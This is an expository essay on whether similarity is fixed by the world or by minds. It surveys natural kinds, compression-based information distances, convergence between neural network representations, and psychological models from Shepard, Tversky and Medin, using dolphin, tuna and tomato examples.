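| Gives milk | Lives in water | Has fins | Dolphin to tuna | Dolphin to cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The dolphin differs from the tuna only in giving milk, and from the cow in living in water and having fins. The weights in the top row make it more similar to the tuna, and those in the bottom row make it more similar to the cow. The realist therefore needs nature to fix numerically how much more natural one respect is than another.

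Some realists would drop the weights and count natural properties instead. Blumson describes two versions, in which similarity is either the number or the proportion of natural properties that two things share. The two versions can rank pairs differently. If two complicated things share four of the ten natural properties that either has, and two simple things share two of three, the complicated pair is more similar by number and the simple pair by proportion. Counting shared properties can also miss resemblances. If the only natural colour properties are exact shades, a scarlet thing and an orange thing have none in common, yet they still resemble each other. The philosopher David Armstrong therefore lets similar properties contribute as well as shared ones, so the realist has to measure how similar the properties are before measuring how similar the things are.

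### Boyd's clusters and Dupré's cross-cutting kinds

The philosopher Richard Boyd has a theory that depends less on physics. He observes that many properties occur together because something causes them to. Members of a biological species share an anatomy, a diet and a way of behaving, and Boyd thinks the main cause is interbreeding, which keeps the same traits spread across the species. Other philosophers add common descent and environmental pressures as causes. Boyd calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. An individual may lack some of the properties and still belong to the kind, and the properties may change as a species evolves.

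Boyd's kinds are much easier to find than Lewis's properties. A biologist can observe which traits go together and look for the mechanism, without waiting for a final physics. The clusters also suggest a reason to weight traits unequally, since a biologist can infer more about the rest of the animal from a trait that belongs to a rich cluster. The zoologist who gave milk a weight of 0.7 reasoned this way.

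But one animal can belong to several clusters. The dolphin has lungs, warm blood and milk like the cow because of common descent, and a streamlined body and fins like the tuna because both have to move through water. Both clusters are real. Khalidi concedes that we can't determine from Boyd's account which mechanisms an individual must be subject to in order to belong to a kind. Scientists settle this case by case, according to what they want to explain.

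The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky objects that Boyd has misunderstood the aim of biological classification. He argues that taxonomists want to record history, so they classify by descent when it conflicts with similarity. Khalidi replies that this is true only of strict cladists, who recognise a new species only where a lineage has branched. Other taxonomists will recognise one when a single lineage has changed enough. These experts disagree even though they know the same facts, which fits poorly with the idea that the facts alone determine the measure of similarity.

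John Dupré, another philosopher of biology, expects such disagreements and thinks nobody needs to resolve them. On his view, which he calls promiscuous realism, the divisions are real, but there are many of them, they cut across one another, and people with different interests pick out different ones. He denies that any classification is best for all purposes, and says this is the same as denying that one is best independently of any purpose. Mill had already noticed that a zoologist sorts fossils into the families of living species, while a geologist sorts the same fossils by the age of the rock.

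Dupré also holds that everyday classifications, such as those of cooks and fishermen, are as legitimate as scientific ones. Khalidi disagrees, because he thinks that only classifications with an epistemic purpose aim to uncover divisions in nature. His example is the category of aquarium fish, which includes lionfish and leaves out cod because people enjoy looking at lionfish. Once we know that, there is nothing more to learn about the category. Everyday disease categories do have an epistemic purpose, so doctors revised "consumption" after the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium and dropped "hysteria" when it turned out not to be a single disease. "The common cold" survives, although many unrelated viruses cause it, because the advice to wrap up and take precautions in winter is useful.

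Khalidi's restriction gives a taxonomist good reason to ignore the lionfish, but it doesn't help her choose between the zoologist's and the geologist's ways of sorting fossils, since both scientists want knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests and actions. Both ways of sorting could meet that definition, and someone would still have to choose between them based on their interests.

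### Similarity as shared information

Computer scientists have tried to measure similarity without choosing the respects in which to compare things. They count two things as similar if a description of one makes it easy to describe the other. To make this exact, they write each thing as a string of symbols and measure a description by the length of a computer program that produces the string.

- K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.
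- K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has y as an input.

A million repetitions of "ab" have a low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million tosses of a coin almost certainly have a high one, because no program can do much better than list them. The normalized information distance between x and y is then

max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns one string into the other, in whichever direction needs the longer program. Dividing by the complexity of the more complex string puts the result on a scale from about 0, for strings that are nearly the same, to about 1, for strings with no pattern in common.

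This offers a reply to the ugly duckling theorem. Any two objects still share as many classes as any other two, but most classes are arbitrary, and a program needs as many symbols to specify an arbitrary class as it would save by using it. Only patterns with short descriptions reduce the distance. Brevity therefore determines which classes count towards similarity, as naturalness does for Lewis, and nobody has to list the respects in which objects are compared.

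The computer scientist Paul Vitányi and his co-authors also proved that the normalized information distance is universal among distances that run from 0 to 1, that a program can approximate from above, and that don't crowd too many strings around any one string. If any such distance puts two strings close together, the normalized information distance does so too, apart from an error that shrinks as the strings become more complex. It therefore detects every similarity that any of these distances can detect, but that doesn't make it right for a given question. Someone who wants to know whether two animals share an ancestor may not want them to count as close because of some other pattern.

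Nobody can compute the distance exactly. A programmer who finds a 500-symbol program for x knows that K(x) is at most 500. To show that it is exactly 500, she would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will eventually stop and print x.

In practice, people replace K with the size of a compressed file. If Z(x) is the size of x after compression, and xy is the two files joined together, the distance becomes

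(Z(xy) − min{Z(x), Z(y)}) / max{Z(x), Z(y)}

Suppose two files compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately and to 150 together. The distance between them is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to about 220 together, and the distance would be 1.

Compression has a serious weakness when the data are noisy. In *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024) put the same ink print on two pieces of paper with different textures. A compression program rated the images 97.1% different, because the shared print takes few bits to describe and the random grain of each sheet takes many. They prove that the same thing happens whenever two images differ only by random noise. If the shared picture has complexity K(s), and the noise adds N bits to each image, the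 distance is roughly N/(K(s) + N). With 10,000 bits of picture and 500,000 bits of noise, it is 0.98. A finer scan makes the prints appear less similar, because it adds noise faster than it adds picture. Better compression wouldn't help, because the result holds for K itself, the length of the shortest possible description.

### Where the choices come back

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so K depends on the choice of reference machine. It is a well-known theorem that changing machines changes K(x) by no more than the length of a translator, whatever x is, because any general-purpose machine can run a translator for any other. This change may not matter much for a long string such as a genome, but for a short string it can be larger than everything else in the formula. The dolphin's row in the first table was two binary digits long, and a translator might be thousands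 of digits long. As with "green" and "grue", someone can also design a machine on which odd properties have short programs.

The choice of string matters more. A program compares strings rather than animals or concepts, so somebody has to choose a string to represent the dolphin, and that choice determines the respects in which it is compared before any compression starts. If we use the word "dolphin", we compare spelling. If we use genomes, we compare something close to ancestry, and the cow is likely to come out nearer to the dolphin than the tuna does. Photographs might favour the tuna, since both pictures are mostly blue. Encyclopedia articles would reflect what their writers thought worth including.

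Vitányi and Rudi Cilibrasi found a way to compare concepts without encoding their content, by counting web pages. They treat a word as having a short code if it appears on many pages. If f(x) is the number of pages that contain the word x, f(x, y) the number that contain both words, and N the total number of pages in the index, the distance is

(max{log f(x), log f(y)} − log f(x, y)) / (log N − min{log f(x), log f(y)})

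In their example, Google returned 46,700,000 pages for "horse", 12,200,000 for "rider" and 2,630,000 for both, out of 8,058,044,651 indexed pages. Using logarithms to base 10, the numerator is 7.669 − 6.420 = 1.249 and the denominator is 9.906 − 7.086 = 2.820, so the distance is about 0.443. The same calculation gave about 0.460 when the index was about half that size, so the result didn't depend much on the size of the index.

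This distance measures usage. It places horses near riders because people often write about them together, but a horse isn't much like a rider. A taxonomist who sorted things into kinds by this distance might put the horse with the saddle rather than with the zebra. Page counts also reflect what people find worth writing about, so any interests and values that shape their writing shape the distance too.

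### Descriptions of limited length

Achille and colleagues deal with noise differently, by limiting the length of the description. Given only a few words, a describer will mention what a picture shows and leave out the grain of the paper. They apply this to a picture of a red Fiat 500 and one of a red Ferrari. With very few words, "a red car" fits both equally well, so the distance is zero. With a slightly higher limit, the best descriptions of the individual pictures are "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari", while the best description of both is only "Italian car brand".

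The distance at a given length limit is the accuracy lost by swapping the two descriptions, averaged over the two pictures. This distance grows as the limit rises, so Achille and colleagues plot it as a curve. For a single number, they use the area under the curve up to some maximum length. They use trained models to write the descriptions and score how well they fit.

They tested the method on pairs of images that people had rated for similarity. It scored 81.44, where 100 would mean that it ranked the pairs exactly as people did. CLIP, a widely used model that learns to match images with captions, scored 72.08, and an earlier method that compares the likely continuations of two descriptions scored 81.47. Agreement with people was highest when the maximum description length was fairly small, and fell when they allowed longer descriptions. People's ratings seem to depend on how soon a difference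 appears rather than on the total number of differences. This gives a designer a reason to choose a short limit, but only because it matches human ratings better. Nothing in the images determines what the limit should be.

Achille and colleagues prove that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. If we allow every possible description, we must include "whatever shorter description would fit this picture best, after trying them all", which is as good for a Ferrari as for a cathedral. Every pair of pictures then shares a best description, so every distance is zero and, as in the ugly duckling theorem, all pairs are equally similar. To get a useful result, someone has to restrict the descriptions, for example to English sentences, and Achille and colleagues acknowledge that their own restriction is not canonical.

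The measured similarity also depends on the instructions given to the model. They compared a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. The two images of Notre-Dame were closest when they asked the model to describe content, and the two paintings were closest when they asked it to describe style. They regard this as an advantage because it lets users choose the respect they care about. That is sensible in a tool, but it means conceding Goodman's point that similarity depends on the respect in which things are compared.

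### Whether different minds find the same concepts

If the world fixes which things are similar, very different learners should independently arrive at the same concepts. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gas contains far too many molecules to track, but someone who wants to predict its effects at a distance needs little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks that for most parts of the world, too, only a small summary matters far away, and that a wide range of minds will come to use the same summaries as their concepts.

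Wentworth thinks values influence which concepts a mind uses, but the world fixes the set it can choose from. An alien who observed the Earth but didn't care about anything on its surface might have no concept of a tree. Still, he expects no continuous range of concepts that are almost, but not quite, "tree".

One objection is that concepts vary with the task. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a reference island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and the navigators were just as baffled by bird's-eye charts, though both groups were crossing the same ocean. Another objection is that concepts might shift gradually with a mind's values and methods, like the colours in a palette. The best hundred colours for storing a photograph of a dog change slightly if the dog moves or if the programmer measures colour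 error differently.

Wentworth replies that such differences are small. He imagines a scatter of points in six clumps. Different methods may disagree slightly about the edges, but they will find six clusters, or two if they look only at height, or three if they look only at horizontal position, with no smooth series of options in between. This is a fair defence of the claim that concepts are discrete, but it concedes a lot about measuring similarity. Looking only at height gives horizontal position a weight of zero, so the number of clusters depends on the weights, which the hypothesis doesn't specify.

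Artificial neural networks allow a partial test of this view, because researchers can compare which items different networks represent as similar. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT argued that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether the items closest to each other in one model were also closest in the other. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely. The match was still weak, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was due to noise or real differences.

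Later tests have had mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell translated the internal codes of one text model into those of another without any matched examples. That should be possible only if the two models arrange texts in much the same pattern, and it worked for models with different designs and training data. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that the usual scores for agreement between networks rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real agreement. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. Vision and language models still tended to agree on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. If this result holds, the networks share something closer to a list of nearest matches than to a measure of distance.

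The reason for the agreement is also unclear. Huh and colleagues think that the networks agree because they are modelling the same world. But most of them learn similar tasks from overlapping collections of text and pictures from the internet. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so two networks could agree because both had learned what people tend to notice. Using different training sets doesn't rule this out if people with similar interests produced all of them.

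Agreement would be better evidence of structure in the world if the networks learned unrelated tasks from data that nobody had selected, such as continuous recordings from ocean sensors. Even then, the different tasks could make the networks disagree, just as different labels led to different weights in the dolphin example.

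## The view that human minds fix which things are similar

If neural networks agree because people chose their training data, their agreement may be better evidence about people than about the world. Anyone who thinks similarity is a fact about human minds can accept that. On this view, a dolphin is more similar to a tuna than to a cow if people perceive, remember and reason about it that way. A psychologist can test whether they do and report the result without any opinion about how people ought to classify dolphins.

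In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) says that he intends his axioms only to describe how people judge similarity, unlike the axioms of the standard theory of choice under risk, which are principles of rational behaviour.

The raters' values may still affect their ratings. People might judge two animals similar because their religion forbids eating either. But an anthropologist can report this without following those rules.

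### From ratings to a map

Psychologists often use multidimensional scaling to turn people's similarity judgements into a measure. This statistical method places things in a space so that the less alike people find two things, the farther apart they are. Suppose a group of people rate the similarity of each pair of four animals from 0 to 10, and these are their average ratings.

| | Tuna | Cow | Hen |
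|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tuna | | 5 | 6 |
| Cow | | | 7 |

The researcher then works through these steps, usually with a computer:

1. She subtracts each rating from 10 to get a dissimilarity. The dolphin is 3 from the tuna, 4 from the cow and 5 from the hen.
2. She chooses a number of dimensions and places the animals at arbitrary points.
3. She measures the distances between the points and compares them with the dissimilarities. One common measure of misfit is the sum of the squared differences.
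4. She moves the points slightly to reduce the misfit, and repeats this until no small move helps.
5. She tries again with a different number of dimensions.

One dimension isn't enough. The dolphin is 3 from the tuna and the tuna is 4 from the hen, so on a line the dolphin and the hen would be 1 or 7 apart, but their rated distance is 5. Two dimensions fit the ratings exactly. The animals sit at the corners of a rectangle 3 units wide and 4 units high, with the dolphin and the tuna at the bottom, the cow and the hen at the top, and the dolphin and the cow on the left.

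The two animals on the left give milk, and the two at the bottom live in water. Nobody told the raters to consider milk or water, and nobody chose any weights. The rectangle is taller than it is wide, so habitat made more difference to these raters than milk did. The method therefore seems to recover from the data the features and weights that someone had to choose in earlier examples.

The researcher still has to interpret the dimensions herself, and "gives milk" fits the left-hand side no better than "doesn't lay eggs". The ratings don't determine which directions count as the dimensions either, because rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged. Real ratings never fit this neatly, and extra dimensions nearly always reduce the misfit, so she has to weigh accuracy against simplicity when choosing how many to use, as scientists do when they fit a curve.

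She also has to choose a distance formula. The rectangle fits only if distance is measured in a straight line. The dolphin would be 7 from the hen by the city-block formula. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, mention an experiment by Melara, Marks and Lesko in which the instructions people received could change which formula fit better. These decisions mostly involve epistemic values.

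### Shepard's law of generalization

The American psychologist Roger Shepard used such maps to look for a general law of mind. People and animals generalize, which means that they respond to a new thing as they have learned to respond to an old one. A bird that has eaten a bitter red berry may avoid an orange berry too. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the probability of generalizing falls exponentially with distance in psychological space:

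g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here k sets how quickly the probability falls. If the bird generalizes half the time to a berry one unit away, it will do so a quarter of the time at two units and an eighth at three.

Shepard built the space assuming only that generalization decreases as distance grows. Many curves decrease, so the exponential shape is a finding rather than an assumption. He also found that the city-block distance formula fits well when people can easily attend to the dimensions separately, as with size and angle, and that the straight-line formula fits well when they perceive the dimensions together, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour.

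Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise his explanation. The bird assumes that the bitter berry lies in a region of the space containing only bitter berries, but it doesn't know the region's position or size. In one dimension, suppose the region has width s and is equally likely to be in any position that includes the first berry. The chance that it also includes a second berry at distance d is then 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. For example, a berry one unit away has a three in four chance of falling inside a region four units wide.

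Since the bird doesn't know the width, we average over the possible widths. If their probability density is k²s·e^(−ks), which makes very narrow and very wide regions unlikely, the average is exactly e^(−kd). Many other assumptions about width give nearly the same curve. As the bird tastes more berries and learns where the region ends, its responses should move from this curve towards the real pattern of bitterness.

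The law has support well beyond the laboratory stimuli that psychologists first used. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends it to photographs, using three sets of natural images and 2,406 participants in the United States. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, honeybees also followed the law when they generalized over the distance and direction of a landmark.

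Moral or political values are unlikely to explain the bees' behaviour. But Shepard's law only converts distances into probabilities of generalizing, and the distances have to come from data about particular minds. A zoologist and a fisherman could both follow the law exactly and still disagree about whether a dolphin is nearer to a cow or a tuna.

### Tversky's contrast model

Tversky doubted that psychological similarity behaves like distance at all. He thought that dimensions work well for colours and tones, but that people compare faces, countries or personalities by their features. In his contrast model, the similarity of A to B is

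S(A,B) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

A∩B is the set of features that A and B share, A−B is the set that only A has, and B−A is the set that only B has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, meaning how much it stands out. The weights θ, α and β set how much each of the three sets counts.

Tversky tested the model on twelve vehicles, including a bus, a raft and an elevator. One group of 48 people rated the similarity of every pair, and another group of 40 listed each vehicle's features. A simple count of shared and distinctive features correlated at 0.72 with the ratings. When Tversky also accounted for how many people had mentioned each feature, the correlation rose to 0.87. So one group's lists predicted the other group's ratings fairly well, as we'd expect if the two groups were using similar mental representations.

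*On the similarity of features* raises a problem with starting from features. People identify a feature by judging that things are alike, so a list of features already contains judgements of similarity. Someone who writes "has wheels" for both a bus and a cart has decided that their wheels are similar enough to count as the same feature. The model is therefore less useful for explaining where similarity comes from, although it can still predict ratings.

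### Evidence against a fixed distance

In Tversky's model, similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison, whereas distance is the same in both directions. He proposed that people concentrate on the subject of a comparison, so the weight on the subject's distinctive features, α, is greater than the weight on the other item's, β. Suppose North Korea and China share features with a total salience of 5, China's distinctive features have a salience of 6, and North Korea's have a salience of 2. If θ, the weight on shared features, is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5.

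Tversky tested this prediction on Israeli students, using 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. When he asked 69 students which wording they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. He then had two groups of 77 rate how similar the countries in each pair were on a 20-point scale. The second group saw the countries in the opposite order. Average ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first.

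A similar pattern appeared in a task without ratings. Tversky and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people pairs of block letters for about a millisecond each and asked whether the two letters were identical. People knew in advance which letter was the standard. They mistook a simpler letter for a standard that contained it, such as F for E, in 17.1% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in 12.4%.

These effects are modest, and Tversky accepts that symmetry is a useful approximation in many contexts. A researcher can average the two directions and draw an ordinary map if she doesn't need to predict the difference between them.

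Tversky's evidence against the triangle inequality is weaker. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba resembled Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. The conceptual distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems greater than the other two distances combined. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and he says that it doesn't necessarily refute the inequality.

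A rating scale has no natural zero, which makes the triangle inequality hard to test. If the three dissimilarities are 2, 3 and 9, the inequality fails because 9 is more than 2 + 3. Adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy it, and the ratings give no way to tell which set of numbers is right. According to Medin and colleagues, Tversky and Itamar Gati later found that things which differ on two dimensions can seem less alike than their differences on each dimension would predict. This makes simple distance formulas harder to defend, but it violates the triangle inequality only if the excess is large enough.

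The wording of the question can matter more than the choice between a map and a list of features. Tversky asked 30 students which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and asked another 30 which pair was more different. In the first group, 67% chose the two Germanies, and so did 70% of the second. Tversky's explanation is that people pay more attention to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference. The students knew a lot about the two Germanies, so they could think of many of both.

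### Which country is most like Austria?

In his best-known experiment, Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, but the third option was Poland for one group and Norway for the other.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
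| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway changed the most common choice for the country most similar to Austria from Sweden to Hungary. Tversky thought that people group the options and then give more weight to the features that define the groups. With Poland on the list, the natural division was between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. With Norway on the list, Sweden and Norway formed a Scandinavian pair and left Austria with Hungary. Across twenty sets of countries, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

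But Norway may have taken votes from Sweden. Together, the two Scandinavian countries received 49% of the votes in the first group and 40% in the second, and the two communist countries received the rest. The remaining difference is 9 points, or about three students in a group of 35.

Evers and Lakens (2014) examined this explanation in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. They replicated the effect at an average of 4.75%, but found no sign of it once they had ruled out vote-taking of this kind. *Features of similarity*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, gives the remaining effect as 0.41%, which isn't statistically significant. The experiment shows that a researcher who asks "which is most similar?" can get a different winner by changing the list, but it doesn't establish that each person's sense of similarity changes with the options.

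### How a comparison selects its own respects

Medin and colleagues take up Goodman's complaint that calling two things similar means nothing until someone says in what respects. They agree that the respects vary, but argue that comparing two things helps to select them. When people compare England with the United States, they retrieve only some of what they know about both. If they think of English football, they look for something that corresponds to it in America, and may remember that the United States has played in the World Cup.

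In their first experiment, 24 students described pairs of drawings. One ambiguous drawing could have three or four prongs, depending on whether the viewer counted a stub at the end. Students who saw it beside a shape with three clear prongs tended to say it had three, and those who saw it beside a shape with four tended to say four. Across all the ambiguous drawings, people chose the description that matched the other shape about three times as often as the one that didn't. So people don't always have a finished list of features before they start comparing.

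In their third experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words on a nine-point scale. When they rated each pair separately, "sunrise" was closer to "sunbeam" (5.2) than to "sunset" (4.6). When they saw all three words together, "sunset" rose to 6.4 and "sunbeam" was almost unchanged at 5.1. Medin and colleagues think that people who see only "sunrise" and "sunset" notice that they are opposites, and that adding "sunbeam" draws attention to what the two share. Ratings shifted in this direction in seven of the eight sets that contained opposites, but the order rarely reversed completely.

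People also compare how parts are arranged. Savić and Sample give the example of ▼●▼, which people find more like ■●■ than like ●▼▼. A plain list of features would make ▼●▼ and ●▼▼ identical, because they contain the same shapes. People instead match the middle of one pattern with the middle of the other, and the ends with the ends.

Goodman called similarity a chameleon. Medin and colleagues compare it instead to two chameleons yoked together, each limiting how the other can change. They also think Goodman missed why people don't say in which respects things are similar. If someone says that an unfamiliar animal is like a zebra, we can guess that it has hooves, even if the speaker never thought about hooves.

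This is a good reply to the charge that similarity is arbitrary. If psychologists can predict which respects people will use in a given comparison, then they can study similarity in that comparison scientifically. But they get a different measure for each context, so a taxonomist still has to choose between contexts. Medin and colleagues acknowledge that they have a framework and not yet a complete model of how people choose respects. Psychologists haven't settled on a formula either. Gentner objects to one attempt to combine Tversky's model with Shepard's because it sets α to 0 and β to 1, although Tversky held that α is larger.

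### How much people differ

Averaging hides differences between people, which are large even for ordinary words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Half judged animals and half politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Everyone answered each question twice and guessed what percentage of people would agree with them.

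People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues put agreement between different people at only 50%. That figure is hard to interpret, because two people who choose at random between two options also agree half the time. It probably measures something stricter than simple agreement, since some concepts scored as low as 33%, and average agreement between pairs of people on a two-way choice can't fall that far below half.

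Their more informative main analysis used a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar answers. The model adds a group only if this improves its predictions of the answers enough to justify the extra complexity. It also allows for the 12% of answers that people changed. Each group represents one version of the concept. The model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

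To estimate how many versions they had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many species in a sample appear only once, the area probably contains others not yet found. Similarly, many groups with a single member suggest more versions in the population. They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions. The lower estimates come from the sample itself, and the higher ones depend on this extrapolation.

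The versions aren't equally common. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version for animals, depending on the animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of versions was similar. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

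Most participants were unaware of these differences. They tended to expect about two thirds of people to agree with them, whatever the true proportion. Even those whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. A taxonomist who relies on her own sense of what is obviously similar may therefore not know how unusual her judgements are.

People may mean the same thing by "finch" and know the same facts about finches, but some may give more weight to size than to flight. Whether people differ in meaning or in weighting, someone building a similarity measure has the same problem, because the two groups need different distances.

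### Expertise and culture

Some differences come from knowledge. Medin and colleagues describe a study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. Children change in a comparable way as they learn more. A five-year-old asked why a cloud is like a sponge typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back.

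Asking experts which things are similar works for physics problems, since the experts' grouping helps people to solve them. It's less clear that this works for the dolphin, because zoologists and fishermen are both experts and have learned to attend to different things.

There is less evidence on culture. Savić and Sample list it among the factors that affect similarity, along with goals, context and development. But Tversky studied Israeli students, and Marti and colleagues studied Americans, whom they describe as a relatively homogeneous group. Marti and colleagues expect that comparisons across cultures might reveal more variety. Tversky's examples suggest that much depends on shared background, since few students today would group Poland with Hungary as communist countries.

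### Scaling with individual weights

Psychologists have long known that an average can misrepresent everyone. Suppose half the raters give the dolphin and the tuna a 9 for similarity and the dolphin and the cow a 3, and the other half do the opposite. Both pairs average 6, so a map of these averages would put the dolphin equally far from the tuna and the cow, although no rater sees it that way. Marti and colleagues credit Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick with recognising this problem in 1963 and using scaling to find distinct points of view instead.

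A later method, which J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published in 1970, gives everyone the same map but lets each person stretch or shrink its dimensions. The distance between x and y for person p is

dₚ(x, y) = √( Σ wₚᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here wₚᵢ is the weight that person p gives to dimension i. The computer searches for the combination of shared positions and individual weights that best fits everyone's ratings.

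On the rectangular map, the dolphin and the tuna differ by 3 on the milk dimension, and the dolphin and the cow differ by 4 on the water dimension. For a zoologist who gives milk a weight of 4 and water a weight of 1, the dolphin is √(4 × 9) = 6 from the tuna and √(1 × 16) = 4 from the cow. For a fisherman with the opposite weights, the distances are 3 and 8.

This method also removes most of the freedom to rotate the map. Stretching a map from left to right has a different effect from stretching it along a diagonal, so differences between people show which directions they use. The main limitation is that everyone has to share the same dimensions. If one rater cares whether an animal is sacred and nobody else does, a map whose only dimensions are milk and water can't represent that.

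A separate set of weights for each person describes disagreement much better than an average does. But a taxonomist who needs one measure has to decide whose weights to use or how to combine them.

### Whose judgements, and what they decide

Researchers make a factual claim when they report that these raters, asked this question, judged the dolphin closer to the tuna. The claim can be wrong, and another researcher can check it, so the cognitive view succeeds to that extent.

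Treating people's similarity ratings as *the* measure of similarity requires further decisions, including whose ratings to use. A company that wants to predict what American shoppers will search for should ask American shoppers, simply because that makes the predictions more accurate. But accuracy alone can't tell a government whom to ask when it wants a classification that both zoologists and fishermen will have to follow. It first has to decide whose judgements the classification should reflect. The same problem arises when researchers collect ratings of moral cases, where raters may disagree because of their moral views.

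How we combine people's answers can also change the result. Suppose sixty people rate the dolphin's similarity to the tuna at 6 and to the cow at 5, and forty rate them at 2 and 9. The dolphin is more like the tuna by majority vote, but more like the cow by average rating (6.6 against 4.4). Averaging gives more influence to people who have strong opinions or just like to use the ends of the scale. Someone who wants to predict a typical person's answer has a reason to prefer the majority vote, but we have no such reason until we know what the measure is for.

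Finally, someone has to decide whether to treat the judgements as correct. Savić and Sample describe an experiment in which university students gave "man" and "tie" a high similarity rating because a man might wear a tie. A psychologist should record that rating as it stands, but a taxonomist would be right to ignore it because she wants to group things of the same kind.

In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, although botanists classify it as a fruit, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. The judges could have used a survey to find out how ordinary people group tomatoes, but they would still have had to decide whether the tax should depend on that grouping or on the botanical one.

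## Conceptual spaces and the criteria for a natural concept

Peter Gärdenfors, who developed the theory of conceptual spaces, has proposed a geometric test that might show which grouping of tomatoes makes the better concept, something a survey of how people group them can't do. In his theory, the shape of the region a concept covers helps show whether the concept is natural. If the test works, a taxonomist could reject bad concepts by their geometry, without deciding what matters.

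### Dimensions and domains

A conceptual space consists of quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight and pitch, along which people or animals find things alike or different. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, gives each dimension a geometry. Weight is a line that starts at zero. Pitch runs from low to high but has further structure, because notes that share many overtones sound alike. A note shares the most overtones with its octave, which explains Goodman's observation that middle C resembles the C above it more than the D next to it.

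Some dimensions come only in groups, called domains. Hue, saturation and brightness form one domain, because nobody can see the hue of a colour without also seeing how saturated and bright it is. A concept such as "apple" needs several domains, including colour, shape and taste. Gärdenfors represents it as a set of regions, one or more in each domain, with a salience weight for each domain and information about how the domains vary together.

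The dimensions have several origins. Gärdenfors thinks some are innate, and he borrows Quine's argument that an animal with no inborn sense of similarity could never learn anything, because all stimuli would seem equally alike. Children learn others, such as volume, which they confuse with the height of a liquid in its container until about age five. Some are cultural, such as the circular conception of time in some societies. Scientists add more, as Newton did when he distinguished mass from weight, a difference people can hardly perceive.

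### Prototypes and boundaries

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, so that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Gärdenfors represents the most typical case of each category, its prototype, as a point in the space and assigns every other point to the nearest prototype. Mathematicians call the resulting division a Voronoi tessellation.

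Suppose we score foods from 0 to 10 for how sweet and how seedy they are.

| | Sweetness | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fruit | 8 | 8 |
| Typical vegetable | 2 | 2 |
| Tomato | 3 | 8 |

We measure distance in a straight line, give seeds a weight of 1 and give sweetness a weight of w:

d = √( w × (difference in sweetness)² + (difference in seeds)² )

If w is 1, the tomato is 5 from the fruit prototype and √37, or about 6.1, from the vegetable prototype, so it is a fruit. If w is 2, the distances are √50 and √38, or about 7.1 and 6.2, so it is a vegetable. The tomato and the prototypes stay in place, but the boundary rotates about the midpoint between the prototypes, from the line sweetness + seeds = 10 to the line 2 × sweetness + seeds = 15. It passes through the tomato when w is 1.5.

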